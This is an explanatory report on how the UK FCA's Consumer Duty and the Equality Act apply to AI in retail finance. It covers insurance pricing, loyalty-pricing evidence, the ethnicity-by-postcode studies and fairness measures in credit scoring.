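# The UK Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty and AI in retail finance

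## What the Consumer Duty requires of firms that use AI

The Consumer Duty is a set of Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules that require UK financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, meaning members of the public and, for many products, very small businesses and charities. The rules cover banks, insurers, lenders, investment platforms, advisers and payment companies. They took effect on 31 July 2023 for products then on sale, and a year later for older products that firms had stopped selling.

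Britain has no separate law on AI in finance. A firm that uses a model to set a premium, turn down a loan application or answer a customer's question has the same obligations as if an employee had done the work. HFW's *AI in financial services* states that using AI does not absolve a firm of its regulatory responsibilities.

In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the FCA, 75% of firms were already using AI, up from 58% in 2022, and another 10% planned to start within three years. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind modern chatbots, made up 17% of the uses. The 75% applies only to the firms surveyed, and larger firms tend to adopt AI first. A different survey from early 2025, cited in the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, put adoption across finance and real estate at 21%. The Bank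 and the FCA opened a new survey in July 2026, and its results are expected at the end of the year, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

### How the rules fit together

The Duty has three layers, which the FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) explains. The top layer, the Consumer Principle, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It is the twelfth of the FCA's basic Principles for firms. Where it applies, it replaces two older Principles, on treating customers fairly and communicating clearly, and the FCA considers it more demanding.

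Below the Principle are three cross-cutting rules, which apply to everything a firm does for retail customers:

- A firm must act in good faith, which the FCA defines as honesty, fair and open dealing, and consistency with what customers can reasonably expect.
- It must avoid causing foreseeable harm. Harm is foreseeable if a prudent firm, acting reasonably, could have predicted it from what it knew or ought to have known at the time.
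- It must enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives.

The third layer consists of four "outcomes", each with its own detailed rules. The products and services outcome requires a firm to design a product for a defined group of customers and sell it to that group. The price and value outcome contains the fair value test, under which the price a customer pays must bear a reasonable relationship to the benefits. The consumer understanding outcome requires firms to give people information they can act on, in time to act on it. The consumer support outcome covers what happens after the sale, including whether a customer can complain, switch or cancel without unreasonable obstacles.

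The FCA judges firms under every part of the Duty by what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm in the same line of business that understands its customers' needs. It therefore expects more care over a complex or risky product than over a plain savings account. The Duty does not oblige a firm to act only in the customer's interest, as a trustee must, and it does not protect customers from risks that they understood and accepted.

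### One tool, from design to correction

Suppose a bank builds a tool that checks current-account data for early signs of financial difficulty. When the tool finds them, it messages the customer and offers a plan for repaying an overdraft.

Before the tool contacts anyone, the Duty requires the bank to decide whom the tool is for and what a good result would be for them. If the developers train it only to maximise repayments, it may learn to push costly plans when people are least likely to read the terms. Exploiting customers' behavioural biases is one of the FCA's standard examples of bad faith. Another, which concerns AI directly, is using algorithms in ways that could harm consumers, for instance where they "embed or amplify bias" and certain customers consistently fare worse as a result, unless the firm can justify the difference objectively. Elsewhere in the guidance the FCA ties good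 faith to intent, but the algorithm example has no such condition, so a bank that never meant to disadvantage anyone could still fall within it.

The bank would then test the tool on past accounts, checking whom it missed as well as whom it flagged. A model trained mostly on people with monthly salaries might misclassify the account of someone who lives on disability benefits and casual work, and the bank might then offer help months too late. Failing to check would not excuse the bank, because the FCA expects every firm to collect enough information to act on foreseeable harm, although it expects less data from a small firm than from a large one.

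All four outcomes apply at launch. The plan's interest and fees must represent fair value, including for the different groups who take it up. The message must clearly explain the cost and the alternatives. Customers in distress need to be able to reach a person who can help. The bank might also slow customers down before they accept, which the FCA calls "positive friction" and accepts where it serves the customer. The obligations can extend to people the tool turns away, because the Duty covers prospective customers and how a firm communicates a refusal.

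Firms must also monitor whether any group of customers is getting different outcomes from the rest, and act where one is. The FCA specifically expects them to be able to identify systematically poorer results for vulnerable customers (people especially susceptible to harm because of circumstances such as illness, bereavement or low savings) and for people who share a protected characteristic such as race or disability. It also invites firms to compare their effort on customer outcomes with their effort on sales. For example, a bank that retrained its marketing model every week but its hardship model only once a year would need to explain the difference.

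If the monitoring shows that benefit claimants are getting help late, the bank has to change the tool, even if nobody could have foreseen the fault. It also has to consider putting things right for the people already affected, with money where appropriate and sometimes with an apology.

### Discrimination: the Equality Act test

A gap between groups may also be unlawful under the Equality Act 2010, which applies to anyone providing services to the public in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has its own legislation. The Act restricts discrimination on grounds including age, disability, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation.

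Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably *because of* a protected characteristic. If the bank's tool took sex as an input and offered women worse plans for that reason, the bank could not defend itself by showing that sex made the predictions more accurate. The Act makes exceptions, some of which are important in finance. Firms may use age when they assess risk if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source. Insurers have a similar but narrower exception for disability.

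A rule or practice that a firm applies to everybody is unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, it puts the individual customer at that disadvantage, and the firm cannot show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The late-help problem fits this pattern. Nobody designed the tool to treat disabled customers differently, but a criterion about income patterns works against them. Finding customers who are sliding into debt is a legitimate aim. The bank would have difficulty with proportionality, because a court considers whether a less harmful method would have served the aim about as well. If the bank could have retrained the model on a broader set of accounts at modest cost, its defence looks weak. Courts have also held that saving money is not a legitimate aim by itself.

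Most worries about AI concern indirect discrimination, because models rarely have to use a protected characteristic itself. They can use a proxy, such as a postcode or shopping pattern. The result is proxy discrimination, in which a group is treated worse through data that correlate with membership of it. Sometimes a proxy is so exact that the law treats its use as direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that charging a 61-year-old man was direct sex discrimination, whatever the council's motive. Postcodes correlate much less closely with ethnicity than pension age did with sex, so a pricing or credit model that relies on them would normally be assessed under the test for indirect discrimination.

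The Duty overlaps with the Act. The FCA's reference to objectively justified differences resembles the Act's defence for indirect discrimination, but the Duty also covers people whom the Act does not protect on those grounds, such as the recently bereaved and the poor. It also requires firms to look for unequal outcomes themselves, whereas a claim under the Act usually begins with a customer who suspects discrimination. On price, BDO's *The FCA Consumer Duty* quotes FCA guidance that firms should be able to show that differing results for protected groups represent fair value and are compatible with the Act. These are separate requirements, so a price that meets one may still fail the other. The FCA treats unequal outcomes as a sign of a possible breach of the Duty, not as proof of one.

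### Who answers when something goes wrong

A firm is responsible under the Duty for the AI it uses, including models it bought. A third of the AI uses in a Bank of England survey came from third parties. In a chain of authorised firms, each firm's responsibility depends on its actual influence over customers' outcomes, whatever the contracts say. A company that only provides IT systems does not count as having a material influence, and a software developer without FCA authorisation is outside the Duty altogether. A bank that buys a model from such a developer is therefore answerable for it, even though the bank may not be able to inspect how the model works. In October 2026 the FCA warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (O’Hanlon, 2026) in the trade magazine *Insurance Post*.

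Individuals are also accountable under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Firms assign responsibility for each main area of the business to a named person whom the regulator has approved, and that person must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that, where the Duty applies, the conduct rules also require senior managers themselves to act to deliver good outcomes. It sees working out which manager is responsible for an AI system as an early difficulty. At our imaginary bank, for example, the hardship tool could belong to the head of lending, the head of technology, the chief risk officer or all three.

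To enforce the Duty, the FCA can demand changes, restrict a firm's business, order redress, fine firms and managers, and ban individuals from the industry. It has opened enforcement investigations into fair value.

Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty. Private individuals generally have a right to claim damages when a breach of FCA rules causes them loss, but Parliament let the FCA remove that right for particular rules, and the FCA did so for the Duty. Consumer groups had wanted a right to sue, while firms had objected that it would expose them to litigation over broad and untested standards. A customer instead complains to the firm and then, if still unhappy, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free scheme that decides what is fair and reasonable in each case, taking the FCA's rules into account. Its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Customers can still go to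 court on other grounds, including the Equality Act.

This arrangement suits some AI failures better than others. A customer who loses money because a chatbot gave a wrong answer has a specific event to complain about, but one who pays 8% more than a neighbour because of a model may never find out. One successful complaint can still affect many customers, because the FCA expects firms to apply existing ombudsman decisions to cases with similar facts. It also treats a firm as acting in bad faith if the firm holds back redress to wait for a further ruling. A model repeats its mistakes, so a decision about one account could oblige the bank to review thousands.

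### Existing rules or new ones

The FCA set out its case for relying on rules like these in its AI Update of April 2024, which matched existing requirements, chiefly the Duty and the regime for senior managers, to the risks of AI. It still plans no extra regulations, according to its web page about AI. It argues that existing frameworks already mitigate many of the risks, that flexible standards suit a fast-moving technology better than detailed rules, and that this approach is the best way to support growth and competitiveness. The argument for flexibility has force, because a rulebook that named particular techniques in early 2024 would already need rewriting. But flexible standards help a firm only if it can tell how they apply to its own AI system.

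In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait and see" approach that left consumers exposed to harm. The committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers have to do. It did not ask for a new AI statute.

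*Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reported that all three bodies rejected the label when they replied in April. The FCA restated that its conduct, governance and consumer protection rules already cover AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA also cited a year of extensive contact with industry; its Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms real-world datasets and extra computing power to experiment with AI; and a review of AI in retail finance that it had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors.

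That review both supported and weakened the FCA's argument. In his July report, *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) judged the framework sound and found from 140 written submissions that respondents did not want it changed. But firms did want help interpreting it. They asked how to show good outcomes when a customer's path through a service keeps changing, and what "reasonable steps" a senior manager should take over a system that acts with little supervision. These requests resemble the Committee's, and they came from the firms that have to comply. In October, ahead of the Committee's deadline, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins described the examples as helpful in applying the existing framework, in an analysis published by LawFuel as *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use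 of AI* (2026).

In its guidance on the Duty, the FCA warns that its examples are illustrative, that it may be reasonable to expect more of a firm in a given case, and that complying with the four outcomes does not satisfy everything the Principle and the cross-cutting rules require. The lack of prescription can therefore work against a firm, because its supervisor can decide that a prudent firm would have done more, even if the firm followed every published example. Firms may face this risk in practice. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect supervisory and enforcement action over failings that the FCA has detected at more than 200 companies.

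### Where autonomous systems strain the Duty

Mills worried mainly about what happens as people hand more over to AI. He sorted uses of AI into five levels by the role left to the human, then judged how well each part of the regulatory framework would work. The table shows his assessment of the Duty and the regime for senior managers.

| Human role | What the AI does | Consumer Duty | Senior managers |
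|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works | Works |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with a person | Works | Works |
| Consultant | Recommends; the person decides | Works, with questions about the value and suitability of personalised offers | Works, but may need people to challenge the output |
| Approver | Prepares actions; the person authorises them | Harder to show consent, understanding and fair value | Accountability stays clear, but oversight gets harder |
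| Observer | Acts within set limits; the person monitors | Outcomes and understanding may be hard to show at all | Meaningful control is difficult to demonstrate |

These judgements about where trouble is likely draw on submissions and interviews, and few firms have run systems at the last level for long enough to test them. The bank's hardship tool described so far only makes recommendations. Suppose the bank turns it into agentic AI, meaning AI that acts towards a goal without approval for each step, and lets it move money every night between a customer's savings and overdraft. The customer agreed once, perhaps a year ago. Since then the tool has made hundreds of small decisions, and one of them left too little in the account to cover the rent. Mills concluded that one-off consent may not be enough for continuous action, and that the damage may be done before the customer notices. It is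 also unclear what evidence of "understanding" the bank could produce for a decision the customer never saw.

He also found problems at lower levels of autonomy. A firm that sets prices with AI may struggle to distinguish harmless personalisation from charging people more for nothing extra, and a model may build old biases into a product's design. The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not. It is already under strain at the collaborator stage, because a general-purpose chatbot can influence someone's choice of pension while its maker owes that person nothing under the Duty.

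Mills still advised adapting the framework rather than replacing it. His seven recommendations were for the FCA to:

1. secure and adapt the perimeter, beginning with a review of general-purpose AI tools within three to six months;
2. strengthen coordination with other authorities;
3. monitor the move to autonomous systems and clarify how the Duty and senior managers' responsibilities apply to them;
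4. expand its AI Lab, which helps firms test AI;
5. lay the foundations for agentic finance, with standards for an agent's identity, authority and liability;
6. use AI in its own supervision;
7. develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money.

He left the decisions to the FCA's Board and executives, and *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) presents all seven as matters for the Board to consider. The clearest signs of progress since then are on the third and fifth. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agentic products. On Mills's timetable, the perimeter review would be due between October 2026 and January 2027.

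## Pricing: what market data show about fair value and discrimination

Personalised pricing means using data about individual customers to charge them different prices. Home and motor insurance offer unusually good evidence on when this becomes the overcharging that worried Mills, because the FCA has collected insurers' records of individual policies, including each policy's price and the claims the insurer expected. The records cover prices but not the models behind them, so they are evidence about data-driven pricing in general, including pricing that doesn't use AI.

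### How a model builds a price

An insurer starts by estimating what a customer's claims will cost over the year. A model built on past policies calculates this expected claims cost from details such as the customer's age, vehicle and postcode. The insurer then adds the cost of selling and running the policy, and a margin.

The same details can help predict how a customer will react to a price. The policy statement that concluded the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021) reports that motor customers under 45 had been with their insurer for less than two years on average, and those aged 65 and over for more than four. An insurer can therefore use a customer's age to estimate both the chance of a crash and the chance that the customer will leave if the premium goes up.

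Consider three invented customers who buy the same motor cover:

| Customer | Expected claims | Costs | Margin | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £300 | £50 | £50 | £400 |
| B | £300 | £50 | £170 | £520 |
| C | £420 | £50 | £50 | £520 |

Customer B costs no more to insure than customer A, but pays £520 instead of £400 because the insurer predicts that B is unlikely to switch. The extra £120 is all margin, so B's price raises a question of fair value. Customer C also pays £520, but because C's postcode adds £120 to the expected claims, and the insurer earns the same £50 from C as from A. If most people in that postcode belong to an ethnic minority, C's price may involve proxy discrimination. B and C would see only the £520 price in their quotes, so neither could tell which problem they had.

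### Loyalty pricing and the ban

Customers like B used to be common. According to the web page for the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study*, which ran from 2018 to 2020, insurers used complex techniques to identify people who were likely to renew, then raised their prices at each renewal. The FCA calls this price walking. Six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, and they would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, by paying the average for their risk. Many believed they were getting a competitive price.

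*GI pricing practices market study*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, summarises the FCA's interim finding that a third of the people paying high prices showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability. It also notes that there was no evidence of excessive profits among insurers. Part of what loyal customers overpaid subsidised cheap first-year deals for other people, so the practice moved money between customers as well as from customers to firms.

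Since 1 January 2022, home and motor insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than they would quote an equivalent new customer. If an insurer would quote the new customer £400, for example, it cannot charge £520 at renewal. Insurers must compare prices within the channel through which the customer first bought, and must count cashback, shopping vouchers and free months as price cuts, but not free toys.

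The ban still leaves insurers a lot of freedom. The FCA declined to cap profits or premium increases, or to prescribe which risk factors firms must use. Renewal prices can rise from one year to the next if prices for new customers rise too. An insurer can also treat each of its brands as a separate channel.

For AI, the most important gap in the ban is that it compares B with a new customer like B, not with A. Suppose a model predicts from the first quote that people like B rarely shop around, and the insurer charges all of them £520, whether they are new or existing customers. B's renewal price then equals the new customer's price, so the insurer complies with the ban. Two other rules narrow the gap. The part of the price unrelated to risk must not rise systematically with how long a customer has stayed, and an insurer should notify the FCA if it plans to use factors so closely correlated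 with loyalty that long-standing customers might pay more. PwC's *FCA pricing interventions shake up general insurance* (2021) described the package as restricting "price optimisation" techniques. But B's main protection here is the fair value rule, which is much less precise than the ban.

### What changed after the ban

Three years on, FCA economists tested whether the ban had worked. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) used policies from 16 home insurers, which held about 80% of the home market, and 13 motor insurers, which held about 57% of the motor market. Each firm supplied data on roughly a tenth of its customers from the start of 2019 to March 2024.

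The ban applied to every insurer from the same day, so the economists had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared policies by how much the ban should have affected them. They grouped policies with the same underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group, they measured how steeply the margin rose with each year of loyalty before 2022, after adjusting for differences between customers. They then checked whether prices fell further in the groups where price walking had been heaviest than in the others. This is a version of difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the ban, prices in the heavily and lightly affected groups would have continued to move in parallel.

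In motor insurance, the ban lowered the average price by £6.63 per policy, with a plausible range from £0.68 to £12.59. The average premium after the ban was about £498, so the saving was a little over 1%. Over ten years, the savings would total about £1.6 billion, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had predicted for motor. In home insurance, the economists found no statistically significant effect on prices.

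The price gap between new and existing customers changed in both home and motor insurance after the ban. Existing home customers had paid £95 more on average than new ones, and afterwards they paid £49 more. Almost all of the narrowing came from higher prices for new policies, which rose from £177 to £222 on average, while the average renewal stayed at £272. Because inflation was high, the flat renewal price was a cut in real terms. In motor insurance, new customers had paid £21 more than existing ones and now paid £109 more. Chan and colleagues count this wider gap as a success, because long-standing motor customers are a lower risk on average and had been paying nearly as much as new ones.

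Margins still rise with loyalty, though less steeply than before. FCA supervisors looked into firms where the pattern persisted and mostly accepted their explanations. Some firms had made technical errors, and others charged different margins to different segments of customers. People who choose a policy on price tend to shop around again a year later, so the customers who remain are disproportionately those who accepted a higher margin at the start. The FCA does not treat this as a breach of the ban. B could therefore still exist lawfully under the pricing rules, and the published averages do not show how many customers are in that position.

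The evaluation also describes two ways in which firms might get around the ban. An insurer with several brands can set low prices at one to attract customers, raise them for everyone once the brand is large, and start again with another brand. Or it can rename its existing policy "Gold" and offer new customers a cheaper "Bronze". Data from the comparison site Go.Compare showed that the number of basic "essentials" car policies had almost tripled since the ban, but demand from people short of money could also explain the increase. The economists could not tell whether the people who gained were vulnerable customers who found it hard to shop around or wealthy ones who chose not to, because their data did not identify customers' circumstances.

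Matt Brewis, who used to run the FCA's insurance work, has since said he wishes the regulator had gone "further along the journey of fixing fair ..." (McGee, 2026, *Brewis on regrets the FCA didn't go further on fair value*).

### Postcodes and ethnicity

The main British evidence on cases like C's began with *Discriminatory pricing*, a March 2022 report by the charity Citizens Advice, which reported that people of colour might be paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. The figure came from about 18,000 people who had asked the charity for help with debt in 2021 and had listed their insurance costs in a budget.

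Citizens Advice also obtained 649 quotes for six invented customers in eight English postcodes, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. The researchers kept most details the same, including the car, job and no-claims history. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where more than half of residents were from ethnic minorities.

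Neither exercise could separate ethnicity from risk. People in debt are not typical drivers, and eight postcodes is a small sample. More importantly, the charity had no access to insurers' claims data, so it could not check whether drivers in the more expensive areas cost more to insure. Its 2024 update, based on 20,495 debt clients, found a difference of £307 after adjusting for gender, age, income and disability, but again lacked data on claims or location.

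The Association of British Insurers replied that its members never use ethnicity to set prices. Its director James Dalton said in The National's *Ethnic minority drivers in UK pay more for car insurance* (2022) that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode would pay the same premium if all other factors were equal. Insurers attribute price differences between areas to local claims, crime, types of road and repair prices, according to Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*.

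Dalton's comparison within a single postcode is a good answer to an allegation of direct discrimination, but it does not address the case of C, whose neighbours of every ethnicity pay the same high price. The complaint there is that one group is more likely to live in the expensive postcode, which Dalton's comparison cannot detect. Citizens Advice argued in 2023, in *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year*, that the pattern might amount to indirect discrimination even if firms held no data on ethnicity.

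The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, wanted to know whether other financial markets had the same problem. It commissioned a review of research from Britain and abroad, with interviews of eight experts. *Potential bias in firms' use of consumer data*, published in 2023, reported anecdotal evidence and widespread concern that people with protected characteristics were experiencing bias. It also acknowledged "a notable absence of concrete evidence" that algorithms were directly causing harm. The researchers attributed this to firms' complex and opaque use of data. Outsiders cannot see what information goes into a decision or what follows from it.

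The Panel took the lack of evidence as a reason for concern. That is a reasonable argument for investigating further, but it does not show that the harm exists. The Panel said that only the FCA could settle the question, because only the FCA can demand the data. It asked the FCA to measure any harm and to make firms tell both the FCA and consumers which data fields they use in decisions that affect customers.

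FCA staff published such an analysis for motor insurance in December 2025. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, draws on 6.1 million policies from the dataset used to evaluate the loyalty ban. Insurers had not recorded customers' ethnicity, so the researchers matched postcodes to census figures for small areas of 1,000 to 3,000 people. They then compared premiums after adjusting for the insurer's expected claims cost, the customer's age group, whether the area was urban or rural, and policy details.

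Before these adjustments, premiums were much higher in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. Afterwards most of the difference disappeared, as the results for four of the places in the study show:

| Area | Ethnic minority share | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

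In Luton, the unadjusted difference was almost £300. This evidence suggests that most of the gap Citizens Advice noticed comes from higher expected claims, like C's extra £120, and little from extra margin, like B's. The remainder is small but statistically significant. Barakov and colleagues suggest it might reflect operating costs, other risks, or a surcharge for uncertainty where an insurer has little data on an area. They could not be sure, because even they did not have insurers' full algorithms or lists of risk factors.

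The method may be circular, because the expected claims cost is itself the output of insurers' models. If those models overestimated risk in areas with large minority populations, adjusting for their output would hide the overcharge. The researchers therefore looked at what insurers actually paid out, which also rose with an area's minority share. The difference between expected and actual claims stayed broadly constant across nine-tenths of areas and was slightly larger in the rest. This is reassuring, but 53% of the actual claims figures were missing or zero, so the researchers could not repeat their main analysis with them.

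Accurate predictions would not be enough to establish whether the pricing is proportionate under the Equality Act. That would require testing alternative models that might disadvantage minority drivers less, which FCA staff did not attempt. Major insurers told the FCA that they do not collect data on race or ethnicity, but they could still monitor outcomes by matching postcodes to census data, as the FCA's researchers did.

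### When an accurate price is unaffordable

Even if the estimate of C's higher expected claims is accurate, C may be unable to afford the premium, and driving on the road without insurance is illegal.

A and C illustrate the dispute over finer risk pricing. If half of an insurer's customers are like A and half are like C, and the insurer cannot tell them apart, their expected claims average £360. With the same costs and margin, everyone pays £460. Once the insurer has data that separate the two groups, A's price falls to £400 and C's rises to £520. The total cost of claims stays the same, but customers like C pay more of it.

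One insurer could not easily protect C by ignoring the data. A rival would offer A a price of £400, customers like A would leave, and the first insurer would have to raise its price to £520 for those who remained. Only a rule covering the whole market could keep the shared price, and customers like A would pay more as a result.

Supporters of finer pricing add that it can help people whom cruder categories treat badly. Drivers aged 17 to 24 paid an average of £1,019 in the FCA's data. A careful young driver can use a telematics device, which records how a car is driven, to show that they are a lower risk than their age group suggests. The 2021 rules require insurers to consider this information at renewal when it indicates a lower risk. Better individual data could also reduce insurers' reliance on postcodes. Whether a customer gains or loses from more data therefore depends on what the data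 reveal about them.

The critics' evidence is mostly about who pays more now. For Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025), the University of Bristol collected over 1,000 quotes for a single 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, changing only where she lived. Her premium was 15–20% higher in more deprived areas. In 2023, Citizens Advice found that people of colour were three times as likely as white people to cancel their car insurance. Neither finding isolates the effect of finer pricing, since insurers used postcodes long before machine learning. But they do show who could pay more under finer pricing, and that some people already go without cover.

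The fair value rule does little to help C, because a £50 margin on an accurate estimate of claims is hard to call unreasonable. Protecting C would probably require deciding which risks people should share. According to Financial Institutions News, the government's motor insurance taskforce suggested that the FCA could consider limiting the risk factors insurers use or requiring insurers to publish their pricing models.

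### How far fair value enforcement has gone

At first the FCA pursued fair value without formal investigations. Linklaters' *FCA enforcement of the Consumer Duty* cites early work on savings rates, on charges for financial advice that customers were not receiving, and on GAP insurance, which covers the shortfall when a motor insurer pays out less for a written-off car than its owner paid or still owes. The FCA estimates that its use of the fair value rules saves people who pay for insurance monthly about £157 million a year. According to Global Relay's *FCA final report on premium finance*, the FCA finished its study of those monthly payments in February 2026 and decided against sector-wide measures, leaving firms to carry out robust fair value assessments.

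The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026), published in July, counted 11 open investigations into possible breaches of the Duty, up from six in the previous edition. Several concern fair value. Six involve insurers. Of these, two concern failures that blocked access to accounts and delayed complaints, three concern the handling of home and travel claims and the value of certain products, and one concerns a travel insurer that may have "hollowed out" a policy by removing features. In October, a House of Lords committee said the FCA "must go further" on home and travel insurance (McGee, 2026, *House of Lords criticises the FCA, saying it ‘must go further’*).

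The newsletter briefly describes all 11 cases, and the FCA does not mention AI or a pricing algorithm in any of them. An investigation into whether a price was reasonable could still lead the FCA to examine the model that set it. But the FCA has not yet publicly tested how the fair value rule applies to a customer like B, whose insurer charges more because a model predicts that B will not leave.

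## Credit decisions: what experiments and model tests show

An insurer's model mostly affects what a customer pays, but a lender's model can also determine whether the customer gets the product. A refused applicant leaves no repayment record on that loan, so nobody can check whether the refusal was right. Researchers therefore rely on simulations and experiments as well as market data.

### From application to decision

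A lender uses details that applicants provide, such as their income, and a credit reference agency's record of their past borrowing and repayment. A model built on data from earlier borrowers uses these details to predict the chance of default. The traditional method, logistic regression, gives each detail a fixed weight and adds up the results. Machine learning can also pick up how details interact, for example that heavy credit card use matters more when income is irregular.

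The lender then has to turn the prediction into a decision. Suppose it earns £300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £2,700 on a default. If the chance of default is 10%, the expected gain (90% of £300) and the expected loss (10% of £2,700) are both £270, so the lender breaks even and 10% is the natural cut-off. An applicant with a 12% chance of default would cost the lender £60 on average. The lender can refuse the loan or charge enough interest to earn about £368 if the borrower repays, though the larger repayments may make default more likely. Real lenders also apply other criteria, such as whether the customer can afford the loan.

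### Where bias can enter

FCA staff reviewed research on bias in *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues, 2024), which defines bias as unjustified differences between groups in predictions or decisions. They describe the review as research to encourage debate, not guidance for firms.

Past lending decisions are one source of bias. If a lender's staff used to turn down most applicants from one group, the training data contain few repaid loans from that group, and the model may score new applicants from the group too low. The lender then refuses them too, so the gap in the data persists.

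Credit scores can also be less accurate for people with thin credit files, meaning little or no recorded borrowing. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues cite American research by Blattner and Nelson (2021), who found that scores predicted default less precisely for minority applicants because their credit histories were more often short or missing. Someone who pays reliably but moved to Britain last year may look no safer than other applicants. The FCA warns that people with limited files may face barriers to credit or a greater risk of unaffordable lending, and it consulted until May 2026 on improving how the industry shares credit information. Current-account records could fill some of the gaps, but they can also underrepresent some groups. In a hypothetical case from the 2024 review, a model predicts women's spending less accurately because it uses data from a budgeting app with mostly male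 customers.

Developers also choose what the model predicts. If the target is any missed payment within a year, a casual worker who pays one instalment a week late counts the same as someone who never pays again. The cut-off also matters, because lowering it from 10% to 8% predicted risk mainly affects whichever group has more applicants between those two figures.

Removing race or sex from the data does not solve these problems, because other details can act as proxies, as postcodes can in insurance.

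### Equal errors, unequal approvals

A lender has to decide how to measure bias before correcting it. In a hypothetical example, a lender uses a model to assess two groups of 1,000 applicants. In both groups, the lender refuses 10% of the people who would repay and accepts 20% of those who would default.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| of whom approved | 810 | 720 |
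| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| of whom approved | 20 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 83% | 76% |
| Defaults among those approved | 2.4% | 5.3% |

The error rates are identical, so someone who would repay has the same chance of approval in either group. But Group 2 has a lower approval rate, and its approved borrowers default more than twice as often as Group 1's. To equalise approval rates, which researchers call demographic parity, the lender would have to accept 70 more people from Group 2. Even if all 70 repaid, 4.8% of the group's borrowers would default, still twice the rate in Group 1. If the lender instead tightened the cut-off for Group 2 until the default rates matched, it would turn away more people who would have repaid. As long as the groups repay at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no cut-off can equalise error rates, approval rates and default rates at the same time.

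Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues consider conditional demographic parity a promising measure. It compares approval rates among people who are alike in relevant ways. Suppose that 80% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2 have secure jobs, and that the lender approves 90% of people with secure jobs and 55% of everyone else, whichever group they belong to. The overall approval rates are 83% and 76%, but on this measure there is no bias. That conclusion depends on accepting job security as a fair basis for comparison. If employers discriminate against Group 2, the lender can pass the test while its decisions reproduce the effects of that discrimination. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that wider inequalities are outside a modeller's control.

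*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a comparison in which different definitions of fairness led to markedly different profits and access to credit. Neither the Duty nor the Equality Act prescribes a statistical measure of fairness, so a lender has to choose one and justify it. The justification will be weak if the lender calculated several and reported the one that made its model look best.

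Small samples make any measure less reliable. If Group 2 had only 50 applicants, an observed approval rate of 76% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, which is larger than the gap between the groups. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes a new statistical method for testing whether a credit model is unfair and identifying the variables associated with the unfairness.

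### The limits of each remedy

The simplest remedy for bias is to drop any detail closely associated with a protected group. According to Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, this often fails because the bias moves to the remaining details, and dropping all of those too can sharply reduce accuracy. Developers can instead adjust the values for each group so that the groups look alike. But then the lender treats the same income differently depending on the applicant's group, which many people would see as unfair. The lender also needs to know each new applicant's group.

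Reweighting the training data gives more influence to people who are underrepresented in it. This works well when the problem is a shortage of examples, but it assumes that the few people included from a group are typical of it. Developers can also penalise bias during training. In adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts each person's group from the lending model's predictions, and developers train the lending model to make the second model less accurate. The review rates this among the most promising techniques.

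Once a model is trained, a lender can adjust the predictions or send uncertain cases to staff, who can introduce their own bias. The review cites a study of American bail decisions in which the disparity between Black and white defendants grew when people overrode an algorithm's recommendations.

Most of these techniques handle one characteristic at a time, and reducing a racial gap can widen the gap between men and women. Evidence on how much they reduce accuracy is mixed. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) found that models designed for fairness balanced fairness and accuracy better than standard models did, but the tests used widely available research datasets, not data on a British lender's own applicants.

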